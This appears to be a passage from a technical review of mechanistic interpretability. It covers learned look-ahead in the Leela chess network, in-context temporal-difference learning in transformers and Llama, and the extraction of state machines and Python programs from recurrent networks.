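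To see what the network has learnt, researchers switch off the search and let the policy head choose the move in one pass. A slightly smaller network playing this way reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best humans.

### Three signs of look-ahead

Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, as a language model does for each word, and every layer updates these lists. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. Each head computes a 64 × 64 table that sets how much information every square takes from every other.

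Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether Leela considers future moves or relies only on patterns in the current position. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. They removed those that a much weaker network could solve and those that Leela could not, which left about 22,500. Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4.

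For activation patching, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each board, for example with one pawn removed. They chose alterations that spoiled the solution for Leela but hardly affected the weak network, so that the difference would matter mainly to a player who looks ahead. Then they ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The altered square and the first move's landing square also matter, as expected. The most sensitive of the remaining squares in each puzzle gave an average drop of only 0.55.

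One attention head, L12H12, seems to carry information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing the single entry in its attention table that links these two squares lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 entries together. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, and suspected that the network uses them to work out what a piece could do after the third move. When they blocked information leaving the third move's landing square in the heads for the matching piece, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

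Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the first move's landing square. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights. All the puzzles have a forced line that Leela solves, so the accuracy does not measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games.

The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. In the remaining puzzles, most effects are much weaker, and zeroing the special entry in L12H12 has less effect than zeroing all the others. Jenner and colleagues traced only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares several lines.

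### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same tools to the fifth and seventh moves, and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The fifth move's landing square had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured on the square of the third move, but hardly any when the fifth move was itself a recapture. The third move shows the same pattern, and L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move back to the first in some puzzles. This suggests the network reuses one mechanism at different depths, although a few groups of puzzles do not fit. The seventh move is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, since patching its square had a small effect and a probe found the move only slightly more often than in a random network.

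Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network weighs the two lines against each other. But the published comparisons rest on groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles, and in at least half of the puzzles Leela already gave one move a noticeably higher probability. Cruz could not tell whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. Researchers have traced the competition between routes in Sokoban through a network's weights, but nobody has done the same for lines in chess.

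### Reading a policy from every layer

Jenner and colleagues had excluded the puzzles that Leela fails, since there was no reason to expect the network to represent the correct line. Sandmann and colleagues examined these failures with the logit lens, a technique from research on language models. The lens feeds an intermediate layer's activations into the output head, as if the network ended there. In Leela, this means zeroing what the later layers would add while keeping the rescaling steps between them. The policy head then converts the result into move probabilities.

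The result is a policy for each layer that can play whole games. In a tournament between these policies, the rating rose from 351 for the input to 993 after layer 5, changed little up to layer 11 (1117), and then climbed to 2268 at the output (layer 14, counting from 0). This rise suggests that the earlier layers' policies are meaningful, even though training never required the output head to read those layers.

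The top-ranked move often changes from layer to layer. In one puzzle, the solution is a knight sacrifice that leads to checkmate. Queen moves rank highest at the input, and captures rank highest in the first layers. The sacrifice ranks first at layer 6, but falls behind a queen check at layers 9 and 10 and again behind a quiet rook move at layer 12. It returns to first place at layer 13 and reaches 87.5% in the final output.

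### Forgotten puzzles

In other puzzles, the network ranks the correct move first at some intermediate layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could finish each combination if it played the first move.

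| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| Median probability of the solution at layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the solution at the output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Mean win probability before the solution move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Mean win probability after the solution move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

Sacrifices occur in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution in 68.3% of them. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those require only two moves from the player.

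The researchers repeated all three earlier experiments and found look-ahead largely intact. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and probes could usually find it. Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the solution by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one checkmate puzzle, zeroing that entry reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore still raised the probability of the right move, but not enough to make it the top choice.

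In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher win probability to the position after the solution than to the position after the move the network chose. This comparison requires playing both moves first. In the puzzle position itself, the value head gives a loss a higher probability than a win. The result therefore shows that the network recognises a winning position one move later, but it is little evidence of what the network has worked out beforehand.

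It is also uncertain how often look-ahead produced the intermediate solution. A puzzle counts as forgotten if any earlier layer ranks the right move first. The early and middle layers favour aggressive moves, and most of the solutions are checks or captures, so this preference alone would find some of them by chance. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and layer 13 still ranked the solution first. Zeroing the entry in L12H12 removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, and also zeroing a similar entry in a second head raised this to 44.4%. As a control, zeroing other prominent entries in the two heads removed the solution from first place in 7.5%. Look-ahead is therefore necessary in a good share of these puzzles. The true share is probably higher than measured, because the information can take other routes,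 but no experiment has shown that it is a majority.

### Steering against safe play

To find out what displaces the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of move each layer favours. They used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, which score such things as king safety and threats. For each term they calculated

Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before)],

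where π(m) is a layer's probability for the move m and c is the score. The sum is the change in the score that one would expect from a move drawn from that layer's policy. Early and middle layers favour threats and attacks on the opponent's king. The late layers shift towards protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tested whether this preference causes the forgetting. They calculated which direction in the activations most increases how strongly the final policy responds to the opponent's threats, averaged it over 10,000 positions from computer games, and shifted the layer 13 activations in the opposite direction. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting. Random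 directions helped much less.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors. But the steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than release suppressed answers. Puzzles reward aggression, and a push towards it should help even if no answers had been suppressed. The researchers checked whether the steering merely promotes captures, checks and sacrifices. Terms more closely tied to these moves tended to steer better, but the term for the opponent's threats worked much better than this trend would suggest. When they steered at layer 2 instead, about three quarters of the improvement on the recovered puzzles still arose in the final layer, which fits the idea of a late override. How the network implements the preference is unknown.

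### What an algorithm leaves undecided

To test whether the network's mistakes came from its training targets, Sandmann and colleagues ran the original self-play search, which generated those targets, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the solution, and the solution was its most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. The targets would therefore have favoured the right move if these positions had come up in training, which they probably never did. The final layer seems to apply a heuristic that works in most games to positions where it fails.

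The habit helps more than it hurts. If the network stopped at layer 13, it would gain about 3,800 puzzles and lose about 5,500, because it would play the right first move in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles but in only 76.7% of those it now solves. The errors also matter less in the complete engine, because search corrects most of them. With a search budget of 8 positions, the engine finds the right first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and with 2,048 positions it does so in 99.1%.

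Even with these reservations, finding an algorithm in a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. In 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first one layer before the output. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead would have predicted that Leela would play it. Jenner and colleagues could not have noticed the problem, because they studied only the puzzles Leela solves. A description of an algorithm also has to cover what the rest of the network does with the algorithm's result, and researchers should test that description on cases where the network fails.

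The forgetting appears in every other Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues examined, but they did the causal experiments on only one. They cite studies of language models in which late layers replace a correct intermediate answer because the prompt contains misleading examples or in order to agree with the user. These findings don't show how often a learnt search or plan is overridden in other agents. In the Sokoban network, for instance, the final channels mostly pass the plan on.

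### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

It is also possible to extract knowledge from a chess network without describing a procedure. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players do not have, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines that it had rejected. They looked for the vector with the smallest sum of absolute entries that satisfies

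v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and the rejected line. The small sum pushes most entries to zero and keeps the concept simple. For concepts that the choice avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Unlike the studies of Leela, this method uses the search as well as the network.

The researchers tested whether each resulting vector was useful for teaching. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplify the concept it represents, and kept the concept only if the student then did better on new examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. To select for novelty, they also required that activations from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector better than activations from human games do. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

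Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each grandmaster solved only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the last improvement was one extra puzzle. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. No comparison group practised on unrelated positions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier, so the gain is suggestive at best.

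One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it, because the moved pawn makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. Another concept involved valuing space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson on this concept, but missed AlphaZero's move in a puzzle afterwards.

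Schut and colleagues could relate their concepts to familiar ones such as space or king safety, but each concept is still a direction in AlphaZero's activations and a set of examples from which the grandmasters had to work out the idea. Nobody can run a concept as a program, and it does not describe how AlphaZero decides when the idea applies.

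## Agents that carry a learning algorithm in their activations

The Sokoban and Leela networks stopped learning when their training ended, and they handle every new level or position with skills already stored in their weights. Some other networks, with their weights fixed after training, still get better at an unfamiliar task as they gain experience of it. In such a network, the algorithm to extract is itself a learning rule, and the activations must hold whatever it has learnt so far.

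### Learning with fixed weights

Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward more often, and the better lever varies from session to session. An agent that always pulls the left lever does no better than chance on average, so training over many sessions favours networks that take earlier outcomes into account. This is called meta-reinforcement learning, and *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* describes its two loops for a similar task with four options. The outer loop adjusts the weights over many related tasks, and in the inner loop the agent works on a single task. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, the weights changed only after each session of 500 trials, so the network had to use its hidden state to learn from one trial to the next.

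During in-context reinforcement learning, a network with fixed weights improves at a new task as its context grows. The context is the record of states, actions and rewards so far. A recurrent network has to compress this record into its hidden state, while a transformer can take the whole record as input.

Researchers sometimes produce this ability by imitation. They record an existing learning algorithm as it improves at many tasks, then train a network to predict its next action, so it is unsurprising if the network behaves like the algorithm. Networks trained only to act well or to predict values accurately are more interesting, because their training doesn't specify the learning rule. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) worked out one such case in full in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their transformer reads a record of an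 agent following a fixed policy and estimates the value of a given state, but doesn't choose actions.

### One layer, one step of learning

Temporal difference (TD) learning is a standard way to learn a value function. In its linear form, a list of numbers φ describes each state, and the estimated value is w·φ, the sum of these numbers multiplied by a list of value weights w. When the agent moves from a state φ to a state φ′ and receives the reward r, the TD error is

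δ = r + γw·φ′ − w·φ,

where γ is the discount factor. The error is positive if the reward and the next state together look better than the old estimate. For a whole batch of transitions, numbered by j, one step of learning is

w ← w + α Σ δⱼφⱼ,

where α is the step size. Wang and colleagues also divide by the number of transitions, a factor that α absorbs here, and allow a matrix in place of α.

The transformer receives a table with one column for each transition and a final column for the query, the state whose value it should estimate. A transition's column contains φⱼ, then γφ′ⱼ, and rⱼ at the bottom. The query's column contains its φ followed by zeros. The layers use linear attention, a simplified form that omits the softmax, the operation that normally turns attention scores into positive shares adding up to 1. With suitable weights, a layer leaves the features alone and changes only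 the bottom entry b of each column k:

bₖ ← bₖ + Σ bⱼ × αφⱼ·(γφ′ₖ − φₖ).

The factor after bⱼ is the attention score between columns j and k, and the sum runs over the transitions but not the query.

At the input, every bottom entry is a reward, which is also the TD error for w = 0 because all the estimated values are then zero. Suppose that the entries at some layer are the TD errors δⱼ for the current w. The layer adds (α Σ δⱼφⱼ)·(γφ′ₖ − φₖ) to column k. The first bracket is the change in w from one step of TD learning, so the product is the resulting change in column k's TD error. The new entries are therefore the TD errors for the new w, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The query has no reward or next state, so its bottom entry is −w·φ, and reversing the sign gives the estimated value. The activations never contain w itself, only the TD errors and the estimated value that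 follow from it.

As an example, state A leads to state B with reward 0, and B ends the episode with reward 1. The discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 1. The features are one-hot, meaning each state has its own position in the list, so A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1). The two value weights are therefore the estimated values of A and B, and both start at zero.

| Layers completed | TD error for A | TD error for B | Value of A | Value of B |
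|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first layer corrects the value of B. A has an error only after this correction, because it now leads to a state with nonzero value, and the second layer corrects that error. Both values are then correct, so further layers change nothing. The number of layers therefore limits how far information about a reward can travel. With one-hot features, a reward at the end of a ten-state chain needs ten layers to reach the first state, much as the Sokoban network extends its paths one square at a time. A longer context would add transitions but not learning steps. If states share features, however, correcting one value also shifts others immediately, so this limit is less strict.

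### The weights that training produced

This derivation shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them. To test whether it would, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer network, with the same weights in each layer, on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. Each task was a chain of ten states with its own transition probabilities, rewards and features, and the network received 30 transitions at a time. The training method was itself a form of TD learning, which favored accurate value estimates but did not constrain how the network computed them.

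Two weight matrices define a layer. In the construction, the matrix P is zero except for a 1 in the bottom right corner, so only the bottom entries change. The matrix Q, which produces the attention scores, has two non-zero blocks side by side at the top, −I and I, where I is the identity matrix. These blocks supply the −φₖ and the γφ′ₖ in the score. Training could change every entry of both matrices. Averaged over 30 runs, the trained matrices closely matched this pattern, apart from their overall scale. The same architecture could also have run a rival method, residual gradient, but that requires two more blocks in Q, and these stayed near zero.

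Training didn't always lead to the full pattern. A network with a single layer learnt only the −I block. It doesn't need the other block, because all values start at zero and the next state therefore contributes nothing to the first step. If the features or the transition probabilities were the same in every task, TD learning did not emerge. As in the corridor whose goal never moves, a network can do well on such tasks without a general method. When each layer had its own weights, the first layer came close to the construction, but one of the blocks faded in the later layers. The outputs of these networks still agreed closely with TD learning.

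For ordinary softmax attention, the evidence comes only from the network's outputs. The trained network's value estimates were close to those of TD learning, but they responded differently to small changes in the query, at least on tasks where no linear formula fits the true values. The researchers also used tasks based on CartPole, a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, and reached the same overall conclusion. In all these experiments, the input format placed each state next to its successor and had already multiplied the successor's features by γ. A network given raw experience would have to do both steps itself.

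### Why training might settle there

Wang and colleagues proved that, for a single layer and under symmetry conditions on the features, training on average stays within a small family of weight settings once it has entered. The family includes the TD solution but also other settings, and the proof doesn't show that training enters it.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to many layers with shared weights. They assumed one-hot features and an input that lists every state once, with its reward and the average features of its successors. With the TD weights, the estimate from a network with L layers is then off by at most γᴸ times the largest true value. For γ = 0.9, this bound is 73% of the largest value with three layers and about 4% with 30.

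The same shrinking error explains why training could stop at these weights. Each training update multiplies the prediction error by a gradient, which measures how the output responds to the weights. As the number of layers L increases, the gradient grows at most in proportion to L², while the average error shrinks exponentially, so the average update goes to zero. In the limit of infinite depth, the TD weights are therefore a global minimum of a loss that measures the size of the average update. Training might also stop at other weights, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it reaches these.

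In experiments with 30 layers and 20,000 tasks, training reached this solution, with results averaged over 20 runs. It also did so with Monte Carlo training, which uses the total reward that followed each state, in place of TD learning. This shows that the network isn't merely copying the method that trained it. When the trained networks received ordinary sampled transitions from new tasks, their estimates improved as the context grew.

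The theory's main weakness is that its input lists every state with its average successor, which gives the network a complete transition model. A real agent has to estimate such a model or do without one. Both studies also cover only value estimation. To act well, a network would have to compare actions and decide when to explore, and neither study shows how a procedure for doing this would emerge.

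### TD errors in a language model

Large language models can also learn from rewards described in their prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 70B, a model trained to predict text, on a game with two choices per round. The first choice led to one of two states but earned no reward, and the second earned a reward that depended on both choices. The model often found the best strategy within 30 rounds, the first seven of which were random. A version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance.

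The researchers compared the model's choices with Q-learning, a form of TD learning that assigns a value to each action in each state. Q-learning predicted the choices somewhat better than a variant that ignored future rewards. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of all 80 layers and searched for features that correlated with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learner. The best feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58. Setting it to zero made the model play worse and less like a Q-learner.

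In a second experiment, the model predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid. It predicted the same moves better with the correct rewards in the prompt than with random ones, so it was not just memorising sequences. Its accuracy clearly fell after zeroing four features whose correlation with the TD error was at least 0.75.

The third experiment had no rewards. The model predicted each next node in a random walk through 15 connected nodes. TD learning can still operate here by estimating how often each node will come up in the near future. The best feature had a correlation of 0.60 with this method's errors, compared with 0.18 for a surprise signal based on counting transitions. Zeroing that feature reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Perfect knowledge of the connections would give only about 25%.

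The interventions make it likely that the model uses these features. But a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and it is the best match among many candidates. The control experiments zeroed the features with the lowest correlations, some of which may have been barely active anyway. More importantly, Demircan and colleagues found a quantity that a TD algorithm would need, but have not traced how the model computes it or uses it to update a value. In Wang's small transformers, by contrast, every step of the update is visible in the weights. Llama learnt from text, so the result shows that something like a TD error can arise without reward training, but it does not show what reward training would produce.

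### Tiny networks as descriptions of learning

Another way to extract a learning rule is to fit a second, much smaller network to the learner's choices. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) did this for monkeys, rats, mice and people in six tasks with changing rewards. The networks took the previous action, state and reward as input and often had one to four hidden units. They predicted the next choice better than classical models with the same number of internal variables.

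A network with one unit is small enough to read from a plot. In a task with two options, a single number describes the learner's preference:

L = log(probability of option 1 / probability of option 2).

The researchers plotted the change in L after each trial against L, drawing a separate curve for each combination of choice and outcome. Different learning rules give different curves. After an unrewarded choice, simple model-free learning moves the preference towards indifference. Bayesian learning that assumes exactly one option is good at any time instead moves it towards the other option, because the failure is evidence for that option. The network fitted to one monkey looked more like model-free learning, but its learning rate varied with its current preference.

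Plots of the two-unit network showed a rule that the classical models lacked. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option rather than towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to an ordinary reinforcement learning model, the model predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the tiny network did. The rule can be written as a short equation and tested without the network.

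The method needs a lot of data, typically 500 to 3,000 trials per subject. Distillation from a larger network trained on many subjects reduced this to 350 for one representative mouse. *Recurrent neural network dynamics may not purely reflect cognitive strategies*, a commentary, objects that properties of the fitted network can be mistaken for properties of the learner. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that the equations of their recurrent units limit which curves a tiny network can produce. However, tiny networks fitted to simulated learners with known rules predicted choices as well as the true rules did.

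The same plots work for artificial agents. Ji-An and colleagues used meta-reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on a task in which each action usually leads to one of two states, but sometimes to the other. One state gives a reward more often, and the better state switches without warning. The agent's plots resembled those of a Bayesian learner with a single variable, the belief about which state is currently better. Earlier researchers had instead interpreted the behaviour of such agents as model-based reinforcement learning. The match with the Bayesian learner was inexact because the agent's response also depended somewhat on earlier events, whereas a Bayesian learner's next belief depends only on its current belief and the latest outcome.

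This agent learnt by acting for reward, unlike Llama and Wang's transformers, so it is the closest of these cases to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. But the comparison is based on how its preferences change in a task with only two actions, and nobody has traced the inference through its weights. Such plots also become hard to read with more than a few variables, so researchers who study larger recurrent networks convert the hidden states into state machines or code.

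## Turning hidden states into state machines and code

A recurrent network's hidden state is a list of continuous numbers, but the information it stores may be simple. Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and must report, after each symbol, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. It needs to store only one yes-or-no fact. A finite-state machine, which is a program with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input, can track this with two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

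*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) explains how to extract such a machine from a trained network. At first, the hidden state after each input sequence counts as a separate state, so the sequences 1, 10 and 111 give three states. Two states merge if every possible next symbol leads from both to the same activations. Ideally, only "even" and "odd" remain. This is harder for an agent that plays a video game, because its observations are images and its hidden state almost never takes exactly the same value twice. The researcher has to decide which small differences to ignore before any states can merge.

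### Rounding an agent's memory

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained autoencoders to do this rounding. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The researchers ran a trained recurrent policy, recorded its hidden states and the features it computed from each observation, and trained one autoencoder on the hidden states and another on the features. Each unit in the compressed version can only take the value −1, 0 or 1, so they call these autoencoders quantised bottleneck networks.

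They then inserted both autoencoders into the policy, so that its observations and memory had to pass through a bottleneck. If the policy played worse afterwards, they trained the combined network to match the original policy's action probabilities. Starting from a trained policy was important because they could not train networks with discrete memory to play Atari well from scratch.

Each memory is now one of a finite number of codes. A bottleneck with 64 units allows 3⁶⁴ codes, but the agent visits at most a few thousand of them. Koul and colleagues ran the combined network again and recorded which memory code followed each pair of memory and observation codes, and which action the network chose. The result is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which every state has a fixed output, here an action. A standard algorithm then reduces the machine to the smallest one that behaves the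 same way on the recorded data. The researchers also merged observations that always had the same effect.

They tested the method on tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine, using networks that learnt by imitating correct behaviour. In one family of tasks, the agent has to name a hidden mode that changes over time. In the first version, the current observation is enough to identify the mode. In the second, the observations are useless, so the agent must count steps. In the third, it needs both the observation and the step count. Across the three versions and four combinations of bottleneck sizes, the method found the smallest machine in 11 of 12 cases. In the remaining case, it produced a machine that had 50 states instead of 10 and was 98% accurate. They also tested the method on seven simple formal languages, where the network accepts or rejects a string of 0s and 1s. With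 the larger of two bottlenecks, the extracted machine was exactly right for six of the seven languages.

The Atari networks were trained by reinforcement learning, and nobody knew in advance what their state machines would look like. The ranges in the table cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Score of the network | Score of the machine | States before minimisation | States after | Observations after |
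|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

In Breakout and Space Invaders, the machines score much lower than the networks because the autoencoders reconstruct rare situations poorly. For example, after clearing the first board in Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The machine never does, so the game times out. Training minimizes the autoencoders' average error, so a moment that occurs once per game has little effect on it, no matter how important that moment is.

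The small machines seemed to show how each agent uses its memory. In Pong, each observation leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent reacts to the screen and needs no memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines have only one observation, so their actions don't depend on the screen. In Freeway the agent always moves up, and in Bowling it plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop of actions.

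### What minimisation hides

Two of the original researchers soon revised this reading. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that a single state in a minimised machine can cover unrelated situations. In Pong, frames from different moments of play led to the same state, because minimisation preserves the machine's behaviour but not the meaning of its states. One of their Pong machines had 383 states and 369 observations before minimisation, so its full table would have more than 141,000 entries. The agent meets only a small fraction of these combinations, and the algorithm can fill in the rest with whatever values let it merge more states.

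Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the large machine and simplified only how they drew it. For example, they replaced long chains of states with a single arrow and combined parallel arrows between the same two states. The simplified drawing makes it easier to see the decision points, the states where the next step depends on the observation.

One state machine extracted from a Pong agent had a single decision point in normal play. The agent passed through it once per round and entered one of three loops of moves, each of which won the point. The observations that led to different loops looked almost identical. The ball started each round in a slightly different position depending on whether the round number was odd or even, and the agent's choice followed this difference.

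To test whether such choices mattered, the researchers removed branches one at a time, made the machine take the most common branch instead, and checked its score. They did this for seven Atari games with two bottleneck sizes each. Most of the machines had decision points at first, up to 102 in Space Invaders, but none had any left after pruning, and no score fell. Each machine had become a fixed list of moves that it could play without any input from the screen. Policies trained with a stronger reinforcement learning method gave the same result.

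Koul and colleagues described their Pong agent as purely reactive, using no memory, while a very similar agent could play from memory alone. The two descriptions are compatible because the games were deterministic. The same moves always produce the same frames, so the current frame and the number of steps taken each determine the other. As with the two rules in the corridor, these descriptions are indistinguishable in the training environment. Similarly, the pruning test shows that the agent could have done without the observations, but not that it ignored them.

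In tasks with random starting positions, some decision points remained after pruning and made sense. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, the pruned machine mostly alternates between a state that pushes left and one that pushes right. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity exceeds a threshold. This machine scores 500, the same as the network.

The method was much less effective on Lunar Lander, in which the agent steers a spacecraft to the ground. The machines had about 1,400 states, and pruning reduced the decision points only from 195 to 184 in one case and from 249 to 230 in the other. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes passed through mostly different states, so few states could be merged. Danesh and colleagues suggest that their rounding may be too crude. Alternatively, the agent may have stored many separate move sequences and picked whichever fitted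 best, in which case no compact machine exists.

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two methods for extracting state machines from recurrent policies in tasks where the agent sees only part of its environment. One applies an automata-learning algorithm to records of observations and actions, so it fits the machine to behaviour alone. The other trains the network with an encoding of its hidden states. Both match the network's decisions on sampled runs, so they too have little data on situations that rarely occur.

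### From tables to variables

A state machine becomes unwieldy when the memory holds several independent values. A program that adds up the last five numbers it has seen must store all five. If each number is a single digit, there are 100,000 possible combinations, and a state machine needs a state for each, while ordinary code can store the digits in five variables.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the step from hidden states to variables. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a recurrent network on a task and converts it into Python. The networks learnt from examples of inputs with correct outputs, not from rewards, and none of them is an agent. At each step, a network of this kind computes

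hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) and yₜ = g(hₜ),

where x is the input, h the hidden state and y the output, and f and g are small networks.

MIPS begins by looking for the smallest network that can do the task. The candidates vary in the size of the hidden state and in the width and depth of f and g. MIPS trains larger and larger networks, with five random starts for each size, until one answers every test example correctly. It then works back towards the smallest size that still succeeds. The size it finds is often meaningful. For example, to return the number from k steps ago, the network needed a hidden state of size k + 1, enough to hold the current number and the k before it.

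Even the smallest network has weights that look random, partly because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For any invertible matrix A, a network can store Ah instead of its hidden state h and undo the change wherever it reads the hidden state, without changing its outputs. MIPS chooses an equivalent set of weights that makes the hidden values affect one another as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. Without this step, the program generated for the sum of the last five numbers contains lines such as "next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480". With it, each number moves along a chain of five variables, and the program returns their total.

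The next step is to make the hidden states discrete. When a network stores integers, its hidden states tend to lie on a lattice, a regular grid that may be stretched, slanted or shifted. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides all of them is 1.5. The four values therefore fit the formula

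h = 1.5k + 0.2, with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5.

MIPS can now replace each value with its integer k, even though 4.7, the value for k = 3, never occurred in the examples. In real networks the gaps are not exact multiples, so MIPS tries different tolerances and keeps the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data. For hidden states with several dimensions, it applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of the lattice's cells.

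If a network stores bits, its hidden states form clusters instead. In the network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fall into four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry. The carry alone would be enough to continue the addition, but g computes the output from the hidden state alone, so the hidden state must also contain the output bit.

The four clusters don't come labelled with the pairs of bits they stand for, so MIPS tries all 24 possible labellings and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The labels turn f and g into lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce them, which is called symbolic regression. For addition, the formulas it finds use three bits, the two digits and the old carry. The output bit is 1 if an odd number of these are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. This is the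 standard method of adding column by column. The table shows how it adds 3 (binary 11) and 1, starting with the last digit.

| Step | Digits | Old carry | Output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the output bits are 100, which is 4.

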